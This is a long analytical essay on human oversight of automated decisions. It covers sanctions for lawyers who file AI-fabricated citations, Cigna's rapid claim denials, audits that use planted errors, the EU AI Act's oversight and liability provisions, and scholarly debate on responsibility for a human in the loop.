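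The data can't establish this, because the database counts only discovered cases. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI, or how many false citations go unnoticed. Judges may be looking harder or may have stopped writing about minor incidents. Charlotin depends partly on other people to send him cases, and he may add a case long after the filing. The list also includes people without a lawyer, who can't lose a licence and often lack access to legal databases, as *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out.

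Judges are pessimistic about whether sanctions deter lawyers. An Indiana court found in early 2025 that lighter sanctions had been "insufficient to deter the conduct", as Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* recounts. But judges see only the lawyers whom the threat of sanctions failed to deter, not those who read about a fine and checked their citations.

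Larger fines may still achieve little. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and it takes a minute to confirm that each exists. At $300 an hour, the check costs $100. If one AI-drafted brief in ten contains a fake case and somebody exposes half of these, a $5,000 fine costs a lawyer who doesn't check an average of $250 per brief. Checking was therefore already cheaper with a fine the size of the one in *Mata*. Lawyers who skip it have probably not weighed the risk at all, and a fine of $50,000 has little more effect than one of $5,000 on somebody who thinks there is nothing to find. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) reports that a lawyer in Washington state admitted to "blind trust" in her AI tools. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotes in a draft, and the lawyer asked the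 chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it.

Suspending a lawyer protects clients even if it doesn't deter anyone else. It suits people who continue their misconduct after a warning, like the lawyer in *Flycatcher*.

A proper test of deterrence would check a random sample of briefs for invented citations, including briefs nobody had complained about, before and after a court raised its penalties. Oregon's appeals court would be a good place to try this because it has adopted a schedule of $500 to $1,000 for each invented citation, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal that courts report all AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would improve the count of known cases but still miss the undiscovered ones.

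### Why an unread file stays hidden

A fake citation is close to proof that nobody checked it. In New York, a lawyer who had filed several fake citations swore that she had manually compared her citations with legal databases. The judge found this obviously false, because a manual check "would have instantly shown" that each was fake or inaccurate, and fined her $2,500 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026)). Courts struggle to establish whether looking would have helped in cases involving radiologists and drivers, but here it plainly would have. The opposing lawyer also has good reason to check, because exposing a fake case embarrasses the other side.

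When a chatbot misquotes or misdescribes a real case, the error is harder to catch because somebody has to read the case. The Ohio lawyer had also misused seven real decisions, according to WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026). But anyone with access to a decision can still check the brief against it.

A wrong denial is much weaker evidence that the doctor didn't check. Careful doctors sometimes make one, and a doctor who reads nothing will often be right if the software usually is. The patient sees only the letter and has no professional contesting it for her. Few patients appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% would do so after a PxDx review, and in federal data for 2021, patients appealed about 0.2% of 49 million denials by health insurers, according to PBS News Hour. The public learned about the 1.2-second figure only because reporters obtained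 internal records.

### Time logs and how to game them

Cigna already tracked its doctors' speed, sending them monthly scorecards that showed how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A regulator with access to such records could have found the problem in an afternoon. Requiring insurers to log when a doctor opens a file and when she decides would therefore be an easy and effective safeguard.

A doctor could evade a stricter rule requiring, say, at least 60 seconds per denial. She could open 50 files in separate windows, answer her email for a minute and then deny all 50, and every entry in the log would comply. A regulator could prevent this by counting time on only one open file at a time. The medical director with 121,000 denials in two months would then have needed about 2,000 hours, while a full-time employee works roughly 340 hours in that time.

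Even so, nobody can tell from a log whether the doctor was reading. Tesla drivers learned to pass a similar test by nudging the steering wheel, because it measured movement instead of attention. A minimum review time also tends to become the normal time. If the minimum is one minute, a complicated file that needs ten may get only one. A doctor who can rightly approve a simple claim in 20 seconds also has to wait, unless the rule applies only to denials. Review times are therefore better evidence of neglect than of care. An average of 1.2 seconds proves that doctors did not read the files, but doctors who average 60 seconds may not have read them either. Regulators should use the logs to decide whom to audit.

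### Audits and planted errors

In a sample audit, independent doctors review randomly chosen denials without knowing why the insurer denied them. The sample can be small. If 5% of an insurer's denials were wrong, an audit of 300 would find about 15, and the auditors could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 2.5% and 7.5%. At 15 minutes per file and $200 an hour, this costs $15,000. Unlike appeals, an audit also includes denials where the patient gave up and paid.

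An audit reveals how many patients the insurer wronged, but it may not identify the doctors who sign without reading the files. If the software is right 95% of the time, a doctor who signs everything will also be right 95% of the time. To find her, the auditor can add invented claims that the software will wrongly deny because the codes don't match, even though the file clearly justifies the test. A doctor who reads the file should approve them. If a careful doctor catches 90% of such claims, she will miss three in a row only once in a thousand times, while a doctor who reads nothing will miss them all. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags.

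Planted claims have to look like real ones, or doctors will learn to recognise them. An outside auditor should write them, since an insurer that profits from denials has little reason to make the test difficult. Doctors may resent the test as a trap. But unlike a minimum review time, it is hard to pass without reading the files, because a doctor looking for planted claims has to read every one.

Planted errors would be risky in a law office, because one that slipped through would put a fake citation before a court. They would also be mostly unnecessary, since a colleague or a program can check every citation in the brief.

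### Sanctions for the signer and duties for the firm

The Cigna doctors have a weaker excuse than a driver whose mind wanders. If the former employees are right, the doctors knew each time they signed that they had not read the file, and no emergency forced them to sign. The malpractice standards for treating doctors fit them poorly because they were deciding about payment, not treatment. But a medical board could still ask whether a doctor may sign a medical judgment she never made. Discipline would give other medical directors a reason to refuse to sign without reading the file.

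Most of the responsibility nevertheless belongs to the company. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. If one doctor had refused to sign, Cigna could have given her claims to another. Regulators should therefore limit each doctor's denials to the number she could read, and fine the insurer for exceeding that limit. SB 1120 allows a fine for each failure, so even at $100 per unread denial, an insurer would owe $30 million for 300,000 denials.

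Law firms need duties too, because each lawyer on a team can assume that somebody else has checked. In December 2025 an Illinois court fined a firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The partner had used ChatGPT for part of a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer did review it, but did not think that included checking the cases. The firm had a policy that lawyers must check AI output meticulously, but this did not prevent the mistake. Requiring one named person to open every cited case before filing would have been more effective.

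Some courts now want a written promise from whoever signs a filing. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that Texas has proposed making signers represent that the citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Such a promise may remind a forgetful lawyer to check, but a lawyer who signs briefs without reading them can sign the promise the same way. Attaching a copy of each case takes more work, but the lawyers in *Mata* attached fake ones. A link to the decision in an official database is harder to invent, and the court's filing system could test it automatically and return a brief with a bad link before a judge or opponent spent time on it. Someone would still have to read the case to check whether it supports the argument.

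## The EU AI Act: a duty of oversight placed on organisations

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the company that makes a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it, and the organisation that uses the system to appoint suitable people to do so. The Act does not specify what those people must consider, whereas California's law on insurance denials specifies what a clinician must consider before refusing care. In July 2026 the EU postponed the start of both duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

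A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses (Annex III), which includes hiring, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice. Many medical devices that contain AI are also high-risk, because EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I already require an outside body to assess them. Software that looks for bleeding on brain scans will usually be high-risk for this reason. The Act's articles on oversight don't apply directly to cars, which are governed by EU vehicle law, although vehicle rules are supposed to adopt similar requirements later.

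### What the provider has to build

The Act calls the maker of a system its provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its supervisors to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
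- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 requires a specific check only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

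The item on automation bias is the weakest on the list, because a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. The supervisor must be able to oversee the system "effectively", so a provider arguably hasn't complied if it only displays a warning that changes nobody's behaviour. Outlining the suspicious area on an X-ray, which seemed to reduce missed cancers in Bernstein's experiment, would be a more convincing measure.

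Article 14 also covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a provider who knows that supervisors tend to approve everything can't rely solely on having instructed them to check. The plaintiffs in Florida made a similar argument about Tesla's design.

### What the deployer has to organise

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

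The requirements that supervisors have authority and support could help them most. A recruiter who needs her manager's permission to overrule a ranking of job applicants lacks authority. If she has to review 600 applications a day, she arguably lacks support. But Article 26 sets no maximum workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a regulator would have to argue each case.

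Deployers must keep the logs the system generates automatically for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a hospital, since a patient may learn only a year after a scan that it already showed her tumour.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and weakened a more general duty to train staff. Companies must still support their employees' understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 continues to require competent, trained supervisors for high-risk systems.

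Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants, and a recruiter misses an obvious mistake. Who has broken the Act depends on why she missed it:

| Why the recruiter missed the mistake | Who probably broke the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The screen showed a score but no information that would let her judge it | The provider (Article 14) |
| Her employer gave her ten seconds per applicant | The deployer (Article 26) |
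| She had good information, training and enough time, but approved the list unread | Nobody |

### What the supervisor herself owes

Articles 14 and 26 describe what the supervisor must be able to do, but they don't set a standard of care for her. They leave open how often she must use these abilities, how closely she must look and when she must override the system. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for putting little emphasis on supervisors' own responsibilities, and the final Act did not fill this gap.

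Leaving this open makes sense because the same two articles cover a radiologist with a scan, a teacher with an exam grade and a bank employee with a loan application, and no single rule about checking would suit all three. The organisation also controls most of what determines whether a supervisor can succeed, so fining her for failing under an impossible workload would punish the wrong party.

But under the Act, the provider, who writes the instructions, and the supervisor's employer, who writes her job description, will mostly decide what she should do. Both have an interest in demanding more than she can deliver, because they can then blame her when something goes wrong. The Commission has to publish guidelines on both articles, and could reduce this danger by requiring deployers to state how many cases a supervisor is expected to review and how long a proper review takes. Germany's list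 of duties for the technical supervisor of a driverless car shows that a law can be more precise when it covers only one job.

National law can still hold the recruiter responsible. Her employer could warn or dismiss her for approving lists unread. If her carelessness costs the employer money, the employer may be able to claim some of it from her, though many countries limit such claims. German courts, for example, generally don't make an employee pay for slight negligence, divide the loss between her and her employer if her negligence was ordinary, and can make her pay all of it if she was grossly negligent.

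When a supervisor's failure injures or kills someone, she could also face a charge such as negligent homicide. Criminal law usually punishes an omission only if the defendant had a duty to act, and her appointment under Article 26 might help a prosecutor prove that she had one. But if her employer never gave her the training or authority that the article requires, she can argue that she was not in a position to prevent the harm.

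### Who inspects and who pays the fines

Member states and the European Commission share enforcement, which Marcelin (2026) calls a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. National market surveillance authorities carry out most of it. They can obtain a system's documentation and, under certain conditions, its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*.

The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind them. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. But it supervises deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider. If the recruiter's employer bought the ranking software from a company that built both the software and its language model, the AI Office would inspect the provider and a national authority would inspect the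 employer. If the provider's confusing screen and the employer's excessive workload both contributed to a mistake, the two authorities would have to cooperate to identify both causes.

Breaches of Article 26, or of the provider's duty to comply with Article 14, can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*. A hospital group with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million. Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits, so a firm with a turnover of €50 million could be fined at most €1.5 million.

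The recruiter can't be fined under these rules because she is neither a provider nor a deployer. A self-employed radiologist is a deployer because she uses the system professionally under her own authority, so once the rules apply she could be fined for neglecting her organisational duties, such as keeping logs.

### Why nobody can be fined yet

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a fair reason to delay fines, since companies would have had to guess what regulators wanted, but the delay also leaves people already subject to these systems without the Act's protection for longer.

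Many systems will remain exempt even after those dates. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies of the same model sold later. A company could therefore buy ranking software in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent supervisor, provided that the design has not changed significantly since November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

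Developers update AI software often, so many will probably lose the exemption within a few years. But the rule gives them a reason to postpone major improvements, including ones that would make oversight easier.

### Compensation for people who are harmed

Fines go to the authorities, so a victim who wants compensation has to rely on other laws. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a deployer had failed to monitor a system as instructed, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this failure caused the harmful output.

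According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 and has not offered a replacement. The withdrawal matters less for supervised systems, because the proposal's preamble said there was no need to cover cases in which AI only gave advice and a person then made the harmful decision.

The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, will help some victims. It makes manufacturers, including software developers, strictly liable for defective products. Suppose software misses a bleed on a patient's brain scan, and the patient sues the developer. If her evidence makes the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective. If the developer complies but the software is so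 complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as she shows that they are likely. The developer can try to disprove these presumptions.

A court must also presume a defect if a product violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, a patient could use this rule against software that gave the radiologist no practical way to question its output.

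The directive also makes it harder for developers to benefit from a supervisor's mistake, because a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else's omission contributed to the harm. If the radiologist was also careless, the developer still owes the patient full compensation but can try to recover part of it from the hospital. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the Florida victims all of their compensatory damages instead of a third, provided the court found the car defective.

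This protection has two large gaps. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not a lost job or a refused loan. It also doesn't apply to claims against the deployer or the supervisor. A rejected applicant who blames the recruiter's employer must use other national or EU laws, such as those against discrimination, and may have to prove what happened inside a system she has never seen.

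### How to test whether oversight is effective

The requirement of "effective" oversight in Article 14 is hard to enforce because a regulator can easily check that a company has appointed and trained somebody, but not that she would notice a mistake. An article on a Commission discussion platform, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, suggests that an organisation should be able to reconstruct what a clinician saw when she made a decision, including the confidence score and the version of the model. Such a record would show whether she had a fair chance to notice the mistake, but not whether she usually notices mistakes.

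Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a better definition. Their framework, which grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three ways of achieving this:

- **Handover:** a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.
- **Error detection:** a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
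- **Synergy:** a person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, ideally so well that the two together outperform either alone.

A regulator would need different tests for handover and synergy. To test handover, it could measure how long people take to regain control, as the driving experiments did. To test synergy, it could compare the combined performance of the person and the system with the performance of each alone. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it, so they failed the synergy test, though GPT-4's creators had not designed it as a diagnostic tool for physicians to oversee.

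For error detection, it is not enough to count the mistakes that a supervisor catches. Suppose she reviews 10,000 outputs, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrides 1% of the right ones:

| | 2% of outputs wrong | 0.5% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without her | 200 | 50 |
| Errors she corrects | 120 | 30 |
| Errors she introduces | 98 | about 100 |
| Errors that remain | 178 | about 120 |

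Her skill is the same in both columns, but with the more accurate system she more than doubles the number of errors. She still reduces the total harm from that system by 40% if a missed mistake does ten times as much damage as a needless override. A regulator therefore has to know both of her error rates and how much harm each kind of error does.

Measuring these rates takes many cases. To estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points, a tester needs roughly 90 wrong outputs. If 0.5% of outputs are wrong, an expert would have to recheck about 18,000 ordinary outputs to find that many. Testers can avoid the rechecking by planting errors, like the invented claims that could expose an insurance doctor who doesn't read files. But planted errors have to stay rare, because a supervisor who meets a mistake every few minutes will be more alert than usual. Small deployers would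 have to pool their results, as small hospitals would when they test AI tools.

Experiments with known answers can also show why supervisors fail. In a study by Wang and colleagues, cited by Bauer, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A hospital that found a similar share among its own doctors would have a reason to change how the software presents its results, since more training in reading scans might not help.

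Even a supervisor who does well on such a test can't catch everything. A radiologist who reviews one scan at a time is unlikely to notice that the software has become slightly less accurate for older patients. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend further layers of oversight, such as developers who watch for declining performance across many cases and a compliance officer who can demand changes. A regulator who tested only the radiologist would miss these other layers.

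The most practical approach would be to make large deployers test their supervisors regularly under normal working conditions and keep the results for inspection. Guidance is already appearing, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. But the Act doesn't explicitly require such tests, so regulators would have to derive the requirement from the word "effective".

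### Can a contract prove that somebody is checking?

Until regulators can test oversight, clients may try to secure it by contract. In a paper published in September 2026, Bauer models mathematically how well this could work. The model covers payments that businesses promise each other, not fines under the AI Act.

A hospital might send its scans to an outside firm that uses AI and says its radiologists can catch the AI's mistakes. A cheaper rival employs people who approve whatever the AI reports. Both firms' reports look equally professional, so the hospital can't use them to tell the firms apart. The better firm could offer to pay a large sum whenever it gets a scan wrong. The same promise would cost the rival more, because it makes more mistakes.

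The sum has to exceed the hospital's loss because the hospital can't prove every mistake. Bauer assumes that a client can prove 78% of mistakes in this kind of work. That share falls if the firm checks the AI's reports with a tool built on the same underlying model, because the two tend to make the same errors. With a moderate overlap of 40%, the share drops to 0.78 × 0.60 = 47%. If a mistake costs the hospital €100,000, the firm must promise about €214,000 to compensate the hospital on average.

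Courts may refuse to enforce such a promise. American courts compare an agreed payment with the expected or actual loss, so Bauer assumes that they would allow only €100,000. Since a 2015 decision, English courts have asked whether the payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer makes two assumptions about them:

- If a court accepts that preserving people's ability to catch AI mistakes is a legitimate interest, it enforces up to four times the loss. Otherwise it enforces only the loss itself. The figure of four comes from an English case about default interest.
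- A court accepts this interest only where the payment that people expect courts to enforce is large enough to distinguish good firms from bad ones.

The second assumption makes expectations about what courts will enforce self-fulfilling. These expectations rise only if they start above 1.77 times the loss. If firms and clients expect courts to enforce twice the loss, that is enough in 46% of the cases in Bauer's mix. Courts then enforce four times the loss in those cases and the bare loss in the rest, an average of 0.46 × 4 + 0.54 × 1 = 2.38. Expectations rise past the 2.14 that the hospital needs and eventually reach four. If firms and clients instead start by expecting 1.5 times the loss, that is enough in only about 1% of cases. The average is then 1.03, and expectations fall to the bare loss, at which no promise proves anything.

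Bauer applies this to insurance. In January 2026, insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI. If a firm's own money and insurance can't cover 1.77 times the loss, its promise isn't credible, whatever the courts allow. In the model, courts then find no interest to protect, and expectations fall. If the gap in cover lasts long enough, expectations stay low even after insurance returns.

Bauer checked the logical core of this last argument by computer, so its conclusions follow from its assumptions, but the assumptions may still be false. As Bauer acknowledges, no known court has ruled on whether human checking ability is a legitimate interest, and a single English decision against it would remove the model's more hopeful outcome for England. The second assumption also seems doubtful, because a judge is more likely to examine the contract in front of her than to ask whether similar promises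 work across the market. Bauer chose plausible probabilities rather than measuring them. He also runs a compliance consultancy, which he discloses in the paper.

Businesses could also avoid the problem by drafting the contract differently. English courts limit payments for breaking a contract, but not the price of the service. The hospital could pay a modest basic fee and add a bonus for every quarter in which the firm's radiologists catch, say, 90% of the planted errors. This would reward the checking itself, and the hospital could find out whether anyone was doing it without waiting for a patient to be harmed.

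## The dispute over what a human in the loop can answer for

The EU AI Act, like many other laws, relies on a human in the loop, a person who takes part in an automated decision or can stop it. Scholars disagree about what this person can fairly answer for when the system does harm.

An invented case helps to show how their views differ. A woman watches twenty delivery robots from a control room. Her screen shows each robot's speed and route, with a button to stop it. One robot's software fails to recognise a man kneeling on the pavement to tie his shoe, and the robot breaks his wrist. She can press the button at any moment, but no alarm sounds and the screen shows nothing unusual, so she has no way of knowing when to press it.

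### Why somebody has to answer

People who want a named person to stay answerable argue mainly that victims deserve an explanation from somebody who can give one, and that people take more care when they expect to have to explain themselves. Some critics of autonomous weapons want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, so that a commander can't blame a war crime on the machine.

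But a person can owe an explanation without being to blame. Santoni de Sio (2021), writing with Giulio Mecacci, distinguishes four gaps in responsibility that AI can open:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved can't explain their own part in it.
- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation from the institutions that used the system.
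- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or use the system don't know, or don't care, that preventing harm is their job.

The controller can tell the injured man what was on her screen, but not why the robot failed to detect him. He also needs an explanation from someone who knows the software. Blaming her would not give him that explanation, and it would hardly make other controllers safer, because extra care would not have revealed the kneeling man.

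The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary product transfers control to the user through a manual that describes what the product will do. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is. A manual cannot fully describe what a machine will do if the machine keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. The parents did not expect it to gallop and the maker did not program it to, so perhaps nobody had enough control to be responsible.

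This conclusion relies on too strict a standard of foresight. The maker could not have predicted that particular gallop, but it could have predicted that a robot that changes its own gait might hit a child, and it could have limited the robot's speed. Negligence law generally requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. Arguably, many people tend to be responsible for harm from AI, from the designer to the employer who chose the system, and the difficulty is dividing the responsibility among them.

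Matthias's argument is more convincing in the case of the controller, who lacked the facts she needed to use her button. The injured man could still receive compensation. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can spread the cost through taxes and insurance, much as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest for self-driving cars.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to define when people control a machine well enough to be responsible for what it does. They set two conditions, tracking and tracing, and the mere presence of a person with a button satisfies neither.

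The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. One example of a failure is software that learned to tell photos of wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A robot that stops only for upright shapes has a similar flaw. It usually does what its operators want, but it does not respond to their reason for wanting it, which is to avoid hurting people.

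The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets the condition, even if they all followed the official procedure.

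Responsibility can also be traced to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to react, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Likewise, a pilot should check, or have somebody check, before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. Designers must make that check possible.

The controller's responsibility therefore depends on what she knew when she started her shift. If she knew that the robots fail to detect people close to the ground and still sent one past a playground, she is responsible for that choice. If nobody told her, the responsibility lies with her employer or the designers.

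The theory gives less guidance on how reliable a system has to be and whose reasons it should track. The delivery company wants speed while pedestrians want safety, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose. A court could use the two conditions to identify who was in a position to prevent an accident, but it would still need a standard of care to decide how much that person should have done.

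### Should institutions have to prove that oversight works?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, doubts that putting a person in the loop protects anyone by default. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate anyway. Agencies and vendors can then avoid accountability by blaming the person who was supposed to be checking.

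Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) build on Green's criticism and compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies use to make their products look greener than they are. Adding a person can also have legal value, since it can take a system outside some protections in the EU's data protection law that apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

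Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments, which found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance where the AI was better than the person and improve it where it wasn't. Supervision may therefore add least to the most accurate systems, though a supervisor may still be worth having if she prevents a few disasters.

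Under Green's approach, the delivery company would have to find out how often controllers stop a robot in time when no alarm sounds. A trial would have shown that they almost never do, so the company could not have counted the controller as a safeguard against silent failures. The trial would have to match normal working conditions. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green as saying that people who oversee algorithms have tight schedules and many cases to review.

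The main objection to Green's proposal is that proof takes time, and people may meanwhile be harmed by human decisions that nobody has tested. A fair test should therefore compare the supervised system with current practice, not with perfection. The proposal also concerns governments. A public vote on every delivery robot would be impractical, but a regulator could require the same evidence from a private company.

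### What the person is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that regulators keep falling into a "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator worries about something the machine does badly, adds a person who does it well, and assumes that the combination will have the strengths of both. But a person and a machine working together have problems that neither has alone, such as automation bias. The three disagree about how much good algorithms do, but they agree that regulators need to decide what the person is for.

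They list nine roles. Six of them would require very different things from the controller:

| Role | Purpose | What the controller would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch and fix errors | Notice that a robot is about to hit somebody |
| Resilience | Keep the system safe when it breaks down | Stop the robots when an alarm sounds |
| Friction | Slow decisions down | Confirm before a robot enters a crowded street |
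| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | Explain why a robot took a certain route |
| Dignitary | Treat the people affected with respect | Speak to the injured man herself |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Accept responsibility for the accident |

If the company hired her for resilience, she did her job, because no alarm sounded. If it hired her to correct errors, it gave her a task she could not perform with that screen. If her only function was to bear liability, the company designed her role as a moral crumple zone.

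A court could use these roles to set the standard of care. A bank employee employed to delay large transfers by an hour has done her job if she holds each one for the hour, even if a fraudulent one then goes through. It would be unfair to judge her afterwards as if her job had been to detect fraud.

One weakness of defining roles is that a company can easily write all nine into a job description and expect one busy person to perform them. Crootof and colleagues therefore want regulation to cover the whole system of person and machine, including its design and the organisation around it. They cite railways and nuclear reactors as areas where this has worked, and the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as an example of how not to do it.

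### Moving the duty to deployers and developers

Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, notes that companies may put a person in the loop because the system needs a user or a supervisor, or because they want somebody to absorb the liability. She calls a person used for the last purpose a liability shield. American law makes the shield effective because a company can argue that a user's own mistake reduces or defeats the user's claim, and its contracts can require customers to supervise AI that they cannot understand. HeartWise's licence, which left every medical decision to the clinic, is a simple example of a contract that can protect a company.

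Tschider wants a statute that moves liability to the people outside the loop, who choose the data and design, train and test the system. The statute would regulate that work and let injured people sue companies that do it badly.

Htin would keep negligence as the main rule but define it through three duties:

- **Deployers** must fit the task to human abilities. For example, a judge could write down her reasoning before she sees the software's risk score. Deployers must also train supervisors for failures as well as for normal use.
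- **Developers** must show that their system is robust and that people can oversee it. If it causes harm that nobody can explain, the court presumes negligence unless the developer followed a recognised standard for managing AI risks.
- **Both** must monitor the system after release and report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Once a fault is known, failing to fix it is negligent.

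Under either proposal, the controller would probably owe nothing. Her employer would have to explain why her screen had no video, and the developer would have to explain why its software missed a kneeling man.

Htin's rule for developers is too generous if following a standard is enough to defeat a claim. A company can complete every step of a risk-management process and still sell a robot that doesn't recognise people on the ground. Since *The T.J. Hooper*, courts have treated industry custom as evidence of care rather than conclusive proof, and they should treat compliance with a standard the same way.

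Htin prefers negligence to strict liability because making developers pay for every unforeseeable misuse could discourage innovation and harm open-source projects in particular. But under negligence, if the employer and the developer both took reasonable care, the man with the broken wrist gets none of the compensation he would receive under strict liability.

Shifting the whole duty to companies would also excuse supervisors who could easily have done their job. For example, doctors reportedly signed Cigna's denials without opening the files, and they would have known they were doing so even without better software.

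### A mathematical account of the loop

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute, to distinguish ways of involving a person. They treat the person as the oracle in an oracle machine, an imaginary computer that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question and continue with the answer. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The option to stop the machine doesn't count.

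| Arrangement | Real questions to the person | Example: planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; she can only let the machine finish or stop it | Accept or reject one route |
| Endpoint action | One, and her answer is the final result | Choose one of several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without a fixed limit | Help decide on departure time, roads and stops as the plan develops |

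In mathematical terms, endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the machine makes one query and then halts. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the machine can make any number of queries and use the answers in later steps.

Chiodo and colleagues class Rafaela Vasquez's job in Tempe as trivial monitoring, because she could end the automated driving but not influence how the software drove. Such monitoring can still matter a great deal, since ending the driving in time would probably have saved a life. The delivery controller has the same kind of job but has no windscreen to look through.

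The number of questions a person answers also doesn't determine how much control they have in practice. Chiodo and colleagues observe that answering a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to choosing once from a list of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, options. A person can answer 20 questions but could never read a list that long. A formal right to decide doesn't guarantee a real decision either. In the SCHUFA case, about automated credit scoring, Chiodo and colleagues say a person had the final decision on paper, but the court treated the arrangement as trivial monitoring.

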